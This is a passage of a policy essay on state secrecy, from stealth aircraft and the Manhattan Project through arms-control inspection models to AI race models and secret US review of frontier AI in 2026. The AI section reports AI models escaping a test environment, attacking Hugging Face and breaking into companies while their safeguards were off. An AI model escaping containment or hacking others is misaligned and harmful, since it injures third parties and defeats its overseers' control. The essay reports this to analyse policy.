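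Secret oversight still has some value despite his criticism. A committee can refuse to fund a programme until it gets an answer, and rival parts of the armed forces have an interest in exposing each other's failures. But voters who cannot see how well the overseers are working need a later chance to check, so citizens who consent in advance to a secret can reasonably insist that it should end.

### Stealth aircraft as a test

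American stealth aircraft are a fair test of supervised secrecy, because the United States had a strong military reason to hide them and some members of Congress knew about them. Stealth aircraft reflect very little radar energy back to the enemy. Some of the early research was public, including a Soviet engineer's theory of how edges scatter radar waves. Collier (2026) writes in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* that the government tightened secrecy in 1977. One of the builders of the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, described its security as the tightest since the atomic bomb.

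At first only a handful of legislators knew the details of stealth research, but officials had to tell more of them as the work grew. Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed in August 1980 that the research existed. He explained that more people had come to know about it, partly because Congress was debating a new bomber, and that there had been leaks. Republicans accused him of revealing the secret to help President Carter win re-election. Whatever his motives, the announcement allowed Congress and the public to debate the research, while the details of the aircraft stayed secret for years.

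The F-117 is the best evidence that supervised secrecy can work. It was ready for combat in 1983, and the Air Force flew it only at night until announcing its existence in 1988. Congress had paid for about sixty, and they performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. Yet most legislators had no part in this success. In 1986 Representative Ron Wyden complained that a toy company was selling a model of an aircraft he was not allowed to see. His complaint about access was fair, although the secret was safer than he thought, because the model was mostly guesswork and looked little like the real aircraft.

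The B-2 bomber was a much larger commitment. The Air Force planned to buy 132 of them, and the government had spent more than $20 billion on the programme by the time the aircraft first flew in 1989. That year it published its estimate of the full cost, about $70 billion. The price appalled many legislators, and the United States ended up with only 21 aircraft. The end of the Cold War explains much of this cut, since the B-2 was designed mainly to attack the Soviet Union. But the timing also suggests that the few congressional leaders with clearance had been unable or unwilling to debate the cost as the full Congress later did.

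Collier is more hopeful, arguing that the B-2 bomber led to a framework for reporting to Congress, and that this shows oversight and secrecy can coexist. The present law dates from 1987, when the B-2 was still largely secret, but that was six years after the Air Force chose a company to build it, so the law can't have done much to control the early decisions. It also had little success with the next stealth aircraft.

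The US Navy developed the A-12 attack aircraft as a special access programme. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the programme was going well. Weeks later the aircraft's builders admitted that it was late and would cost far more than agreed. A Navy inquiry found that officials had seen signs of trouble and had not passed them on. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars without getting an aircraft that could fly.

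This is an extreme form of Sagar's difficulty, because the officials running the programme had kept the truth even from Cheney, the defense secretary, so Congress could hardly have learned it from him. Overoptimistic managers also hide bad news in programmes that are not secret, but the access limits probably made hiding it easier, since fewer independent analysts could check the figures.

The companies and the government then spent more than twenty years in court over who should bear the loss. The companies claimed the government had failed to share what it knew about building stealth aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide whether this was true without exposing military secrets, and it left each side with the money it had when the lawsuit began.

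## What rivals infer when they cannot see

A government that hides a weapons programme from its own legislators usually hides it from foreign rivals too, so those rivals have to guess what it is doing. Their guesses depend heavily on what they already believed, because spies learn very little from finding no evidence in a country that hides things well.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is building a weapon, and its spies then find no sign of one. If they would have detected nine out of ten such programmes, its estimate should fall to about 9%. If they would have detected only one in ten, it should fall to about 47%. A more trusting government that started at 10%, and whose equally poor spies also found nothing, would end at about 9% even if the weapon existed.

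Secrecy can therefore alarm a suspicious rival that faces no threat, or reassure a trusting rival that does face one. A government that is unsure also has reason to prepare for the worst, because building a weapon it doesn't need wastes money, while failing to build one it does need could lose it a war.

### The race against a German bomb

In 1939 physicists in America had good reason to fear a German bomb. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission, and Ord reports that German officials held a secret meeting about it on 29 April 1939, followed immediately by a secret project in the war office. The United States was slower, and Lyman Briggs, who ran its first uranium committee, filed away Britain's report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists.

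In June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme, though small-scale research continued. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms factories needed the labour and materials. The Americans did not learn of the decision until late 1944. By Ord's figures, they spent $15 million in the first three years of their own bomb effort and $1.8 billion in the last three, so they spent nearly all the money after the German decision.

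Albert Einstein signed the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). Overestimating Germany's programme probably brought nuclear weapons forward by years, since Congress would have been much less willing to pay for them in peacetime. But even in 1942, the United States had motives other than fear of Germany.

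German secrecy had frightened the Americans, but German physicists made the opposite mistake. In August 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Several at first refused to believe it, because American secrecy had let them assume that they were ahead.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of ICBMs as early as 1959. Analysts feared that a force of that size could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

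In 1961 the United States, which had about 40 ICBMs, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev had been able to exaggerate his arsenal because outsiders could not count missiles in a closed country. He had hoped the Americans would back down, but they built more missiles instead. American secrecy also prolonged the mistake. Photographs from secret U-2 flights had made President Eisenhower doubt that the Soviet Union was ahead, but he would not reveal the flights to prove his critics wrong.

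False estimates explain only part of the build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues count more than 1,000 American ICBMs by 1965, four years after the government learned the estimates were wrong. By then the armed forces, the manufacturers and many politicians wanted the missiles for their own reasons, so correcting the estimates did not stop the programme.

### Soviet biological weapons

Secrecy was more dangerous with Soviet biological weapons because it hid a real programme. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and expanded its own programme, partly in closed cities that most maps left out.

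Western governments suspected a violation, especially after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they badly underestimated its scale. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a large programme that included work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of this.

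Soviet officials had wrongly assumed that the United States was also cheating, and this helped them justify their own work. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, and he recalled in his memoir that the visit convinced him the United States had no comparable programme. The Soviet side had taken 22 years to check Nixon's announcement in person. No senior insider had left the Soviet programme for the West until 17 years after the treaty.

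### When no inspection is acceptable

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because of a transparency-security trade-off: inspectors who can confirm the absence of one weapon will also learn things that would help in a war. Most theories of arms races hold that states arm because each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival look.

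In the model, an arming state could build a new weapon, and an inspecting state could attack or start an arms race to prevent it. In each period, the two states divide something worth 1. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight given to the next period compared with this one | 0.9, so all periods together are worth 10 |
| k | Cost of trying to build the weapon for one period | 0.1 |
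| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds in that period | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded | 0.1 without inspections |
| N | Value to the arming state of its position once it has the weapon | 8 |
| V | Its value from a war fought with its secrets intact | 3 |
| P | Its value if the inspecting state punishes it | 3, or less once inspectors have seen its secrets |
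| W | The inspecting state's value from attacking | 5, or more once it has seen those secrets |
| S | What both sides together save by keeping a deal | 10 − W − P = 2 |

Without a deal, the arming state tries to build the weapon and the inspecting state attacks. War destroys 2 of the 10 available and leaves them with 3 and 5. A deal could make both better off, but it has to satisfy two conditions.

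The first is the transparency requirement. The arming state must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it could gain:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k**

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8. The left-hand side is the reward for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends that reward, either because the weapon appears or because inspectors find the work first. With these numbers, τ must be at least 0.31. The inspecting state reaches only 0.1 without help, so it needs inspections.

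The second is the security requirement. The inspecting state must prefer the deal to attacking with what it has learned. The arming state must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and trying to build the weapon. The total has to be large enough to satisfy both:

**1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

This holds if W is at most about 6.1. Whether a deal is possible depends on how fast W rises as inspections become more thorough. The table is based on the assumption that the arming state loses whatever the inspecting state gains in a war.

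| Rise in W for each extra 0.1 of detection | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe to accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | No |

The lowest useful τ increases down the table because a state that could profitably attack has less to offer in return for compliance. In the last row, no inspection is both thorough enough to deter cheating and safe enough to accept, so the two states fight or arm, although both would have preferred a deal.

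Iraq after 1991 is the clearest real case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Organisation. That organisation had hidden Iraq's weapons work, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. In 2002, the year before the United States invaded, intelligence analysts concluded that the programmes continued, relying almost entirely on presumption. They knew Iraq was skilled at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

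Other cases show why states can limit some weapons and not others. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections. A treaty on mobile missiles followed only in 1987, when negotiators found a form of inspection that revealed fewer secrets.

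Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that there would have been no Iraq War without the trade-off. This is less certain, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever inspectors found. A deal that satisfies both requirements may still not last. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the 1987 treaty has since been abandoned and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Better sensors may not help either. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI can make monitoring more useful for both espionage and checking compliance.

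### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted countries to remove the problem by giving up all their secrets. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his wartime appeals, but he repeated the argument in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* in June 1950, writing that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security" (Bohr, 1950).

The Soviet Union had much more to lose from openness than the United States did. American newspapers already printed a great deal about the country's economy, politics and armed forces. The Soviet government hid such things from its own citizens, so free access would have threatened its hold on power as well as its defences. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, J. Robert Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr knew an open world would not be quite in character for the Soviet Union, and so had wanted to consult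 Moscow very early, while it was still an ally fighting a desperate war.

Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded well to openness. But his spies had already told him about the bomb, so American secrecy only showed him that his allies were hiding it from him and did not trust him.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

The US government made its own attempt in March 1946 with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by advisers under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Oppenheimer was the main scientific author. The report concluded that ordinary inspections could not stop countries from building bombs in secret. It proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards. As *The failed plan to centralize the nukes* describes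 it, the United States would give up its own bombs once these controls were in place.

There were two good reasons for wanting the authority to do the work itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that people who only policed other people's plants would not know enough to recognise a new threat. International ownership would also make cheating easier to spot, because any uranium mine run by a national government would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

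President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. In his speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch offered "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had added swift punishment for violators to the plan, and no country could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and work out the controls later. Talks dragged on until the first Soviet test in 1949 left them little purpose.

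Each proposal failed one of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs, and a survey of Soviet industry would have been very useful for choosing targets. The Soviet plan asked the United States to disarm with no way of detecting a hidden Soviet bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Moscow also refused Baruch's plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so he may not have accepted any plan that stopped it.

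Secrecy weakened the American effort from within. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when leading politicians seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. According to Hatz, they list excessive secrecy among the causes of the plan's failure, and conclude that secrecy can severely damage both an organisation's deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Truman, for example, did not receive an official figure for the American stockpile until April 1947, ten months into negotiations in which he had been offering to give it up. He then learned that it held only about a dozen bombs, none of them assembled.

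Openness came closer to Bohr's hopes forty years later. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, with opening Soviet nuclear and missile defence work to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. In 1989 American visitors to a laser site at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had described as a possible anti-satellite weapon, saw lasers far too weak for that purpose. Gorbachev already wanted to end the arms race, so these visits are better evidence that openness can correct a false belief than that it can create the will to cooperate.

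### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

Rivals can be less safe when each knows what the other is doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

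A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

| What the teams know | Safety of the winner (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | μ / 2e |
| Only their own capability | c / (1 + e) |
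| Both capabilities | (the leader's c − the other's c) / e |

The third formula is derived from the point at which the weaker team would stop trying to win. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must set its safety level below the leader's by more than the capability gap. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, trying to overtake is worthwhile whenever the leader's safety is above 0.3, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3.

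In the model, knowing each other's capability raises the risk of disaster when rivals are close and lowers it when they are far apart. Suppose μ = 2, e = 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are known, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance rises to 70%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.4, the gap of 1.1 lets the leader choose complete safety and still win, so public knowledge reduces the risk from 25% to zero.

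These are the average chances of disaster across all possible pairs of teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Revealing capabilities makes disaster more likely in the first case but less likely in the second, where there is less enmity and capability matters less. (The formula that Armstrong and colleagues print for private knowledge gives 78% instead of 56%, but it seems to contain an error, and the order is the same either way.) Their results are therefore more mixed than their abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know. The zero in the first row is also of little practical use, since serious developers know something about their own ability.

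### Luck and delay

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck by making the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores and on a number m, which they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65% chance when m is 6. The chance approaches 100% as m grows.

Luck weakens the case for secrecy, because cutting safety gives a rival less advantage when the result is uncertain. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer. Whether openness is dangerous therefore depends partly on the technology. A race to refine a design that everyone understands is probably more decisive than a race to find one that works at all.

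Emery-Xu and colleagues offer less convincing historical examples. They suggest that the United States might not have raced to build ICBMs if the Soviet Union had proved that it was far ahead. But the Soviet Union did prove its skill with Sputnik, and the Americans responded by racing harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the two countries being close in the space race, but such gaps are hard to measure independently of how the countries behaved.

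A competitor may care more about whether its rival has stopped racing than about how strong the rival is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and follow. If they find out slowly enough, both can keep racing until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping alone.

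More transparency does not always help, even here. If the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped and so prevent an early halt, though much faster detection makes the halt possible again.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask how long firms can hide new capabilities before restraint breaks down. Here both firms can agree to advance no faster than safety research does. A firm that breaks the agreement gains until its rival notices and starts racing too. The figures below follow from their formula if safety advances at half the firms' top speed and a constant risk of disaster, 0.75 per unit of time, begins when capabilities get ahead of safety. (The other settings are a discount rate of 3, and profits that grow at rate 2 with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate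 1 with its rival's.)

| Time until the rival notices | Value of racing in secret | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| 0.27 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.400 |

Restraint survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.27. It would survive any delay if the risk were above 1, because racing would be too dangerous even in secret, and it would fail at any level of openness if the risk were below 0.5. These models cover two competitors with simple aims, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the models show a benefit of openness that Armstrong and colleagues left out, because the teams in their model choose only once and have no agreement to keep.

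### Sharing what is dangerous

Information about safety can often be separated from information about capability. The rules for storing uranium at Oak Ridge could have protected workers anywhere without revealing how to build a bomb. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take risks because precautions slow them down, so a precaution that slowed them less, and that every team could use, would reduce the pressure to take risks.

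Safety information can still speed up a race if danger was holding a competitor back. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase overall risk, because states deploy immature systems sooner. Germany in 1942 may be an example. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control, and that this worried Hitler. Scientists on the American project had calculated that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Publishing their result might have removed a German doubt, though time and materials mattered far more in the German decision.

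A warning can also reveal progress indirectly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can publish proof of it. Publishing lets outsiders protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if this happens, so in the model they stay silent more often.

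Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is at least 50%. An advanced laboratory loses 2 if the rival speeds up, and any other laboratory loses 1. If publishing a warning is worth 2 to the laboratory before any losses, half of all warnings make the rival speed up. If a subsidy raises that value to 3, laboratories publish 50% more warnings, but three-quarters of all warnings make the rival speed up. The rival still puts the chance that a laboratory which warns is advanced at 50%, so an official who studied only the published warnings would miss the change.

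The risk that a warning will make rivals speed up is not a good argument for silence. Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the total risk, even though some rivals speed up, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. A large enough subsidy for warnings can remove that guarantee, because laboratories may then publish warnings that provoke rivals more than they protect anyone. Adding a confidential channel to a narrower audience can make each public warning much less likely to make a rival speed up.

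## What is secret in AI development, and should a state project be secret?

In late 2026 it was common knowledge that the leading AI companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, and that the US government had written rules for reviewing new models. Few outsiders knew how well the unreleased models worked or what the rules required. Some people want the government to build the most powerful AI itself, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

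### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is an AI developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not the model is released to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

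These people are anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the models are. But in the replies she prints, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

The companies are less secretive about what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. The announcement gave rivals a good idea of the model's mathematical ability without revealing how Anthropic had trained it.

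Some AI companies keep their training methods secret. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Outsiders can't tell how much weight each reason carried. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's weights along with a paper on how it trained the model.

An internal model can harm people who have never heard of it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Anthropic's models also lacked their usual monitoring when they broke into three companies during testing.

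Testers have a sensible reason to switch safeguards off, because a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack. They must then rely on the test environment to contain the model. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, though he did not say which. He also warned that companies' published evaluations may not reflect how they have used a model. A reassuring evaluation of the public version may be weak evidence about the same model running inside the company with its filters off.

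### The unpublished rules for reviewing models

The US government's rules began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

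Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The same month, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

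The order specified that the benchmarks would be secret, but not whether the framework would be. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the framework's details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies it would cover, already knew a good deal about it because they had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies without an invitation, including possible competitors, had to guess what the framework contained.

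The White House at first gave no reason for withholding its AI model evaluation framework. Forlini (2026) could not establish in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* whether officials were protecting national security or avoiding outside advice. One detail leaked almost at once. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would not cover cheaper models whose developers make them openly available.

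On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government departments and offices for the records. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's complaint that officials were choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers got early access, without congressional or public oversight. Two weeks later the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the fact that two senior White House technology officials were involved.

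The group then narrowed its request but had little more success. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials wrote on 30 October that they were withholding all 60 pages they had found, but they included an index with the government's first formal reasons. The last column of the table is a judgement about what an enemy could do with each set of records.

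| Records withheld | Government's grounds | Possible use to an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The framework (7 pages, dated 31 July) | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and internal deliberation or legal advice | Some, if it shows what officials test for |
| A draft executive order that covers the legal authority for the framework (7 pages) | Internal deliberation or legal advice | Very little |
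| 28 messages naming trusted partners (46 pages) | National security, the same law, and confidential business information | Considerable, since spies could target the partners |

The national security ground is puzzling for the framework. The exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had described the framework in August as unclassified. That description may have been wrong, or the document may contain some classified passages. Officials may also have classified it later, which American rules allow even after someone has requested a document, provided a senior official is involved.

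The government has a better case for hiding the partners' names than for hiding its own legal authority. Citizens can accept secret tests under a public rule, as Dennis Thompson's account of democratic secrecy would allow, but they need to know what power officials are using. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

### The NSA and encryption research

The unpublished framework is a shallow secret, because anyone can read the order that created it. The NSA's work with AI companies was a deeper secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not say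 exactly why officials kept it quiet.

This is hard to reconcile with a framework that officials call voluntary. But the June order left the government's other powers in place. According to Forlini, the government used export controls that month to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available. Unless officials publish the rules, a company whose model they reject may have trouble finding out whether it could have refused.

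VandeHei also described a secret that lasted for months. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

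In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption at once. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

There was good reason to hide the mathematics, since an enemy could have used it. It is less clear that the warning had to wait. The newer standards had been available since 2024, so officials could have told organisations to adopt them quickly without explaining why. Delay was also risky, because adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. But China might have inferred from a sudden warning in the summer that there was something worth looking for. VandeHei thought the government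 had handled the problem well.

The agency may now want more lasting controls. Two people familiar with the matter said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on the companies' research, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances and give the government a first look at findings, and that all three companies had paused work. Experts quoted in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) argue that such controls would hurt national security. A first look would also create a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks codes may want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it.

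The NSA denies that it is "slowing down advances in technology" in a statement printed in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It says that foreign spies are targeting AI companies' models, research and people, and that its help lets the companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence". This denial does not rule out a pause in one field of research.

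| What is hidden | Who knows | Who is left out | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of unreleased models | Company staff and some officials | The public, rivals and most researchers | The models are not yet safe to release |
| Training methods | Some company staff | Rivals and the public | Competition and safety |
| The review framework | Officials and participating companies | Other companies, the public and probably most allies | National security, business confidentiality and internal deliberation |
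| Details of the encryption findings | The companies and the NSA | Other researchers and foreign governments | Fear of theft, especially by China |

### The case for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, used the first recommendation in its annual report to urge Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. It wanted AI and data-centre companies to get long-term contracts, and their supplies to get top priority under defence procurement rules.

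In its recommendation, the commission did not say that the project should be secret, or who would control the result. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered little evidence that China's government was itself racing to build AGI. If he was right, the proposal resembled the American bomb project after 1942, when the United States was racing against a German programme that hardly existed.

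Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028 and the core researchers to move into a secure government facility. He thought start-ups could not keep their models from Chinese spies, and that nobody should want start-ups to control such a weapon. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moments to work on safety.

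Protection from theft is the most practical of these arguments. A government can investigate employees' backgrounds, cut a building off from the internet and prosecute people who leak, but it does not always succeed. The NSA lost a collection of its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release in 2016. The following year, criminals and foreign states used some of them in attacks that disrupted hospitals and shipping.

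The risk of theft is a reason for strong security around an AI project, but not for keeping the project itself secret. Spies can steal a model's weights or the methods used to train it, so those need protection. Publishing the project's purpose, budget, safety rules and chain of command would not give them either one.

A lead helps safety only if the people who have it are willing to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because its managers kept going at full speed after they learned that Germany had no bomb. The NSA's statement suggests a similar attitude, since it presents security as a way to develop AI faster. A law could require a national project to pass certain safety tests before it went further, but neither the commission nor Aschenbrenner proposed such a law in detail.

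Public control is the best argument for a state project, but secrecy weakens that control. Voters did not choose the heads of AI companies, and VandeHei points out that the companies secure and police themselves. An elected president and a Congress that controls the budget would in principle have a better claim to decide what to do with a very dangerous capability. But if the government ran the work as a waived special access programme, it might tell only eight members of Congress. The rest of Congress would then know less about the project than the public now knows about Anthropic.

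The cost would also be hard to hide. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent more than $350 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. That is about six times the Pentagon's 2027 budget line for classified research. A national project could use the companies' existing data centres, but thousands of people would notice that the machines had stopped serving customers.

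### How rivals would respond

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the countries it was meant to outpace. If China believed that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, or to lose control of its own AI, it would try to stop the project. It could begin by spying and secretly corrupting a model's training, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

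They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of sabotage already exists and could keep the peace if each side made clear what would provoke it. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

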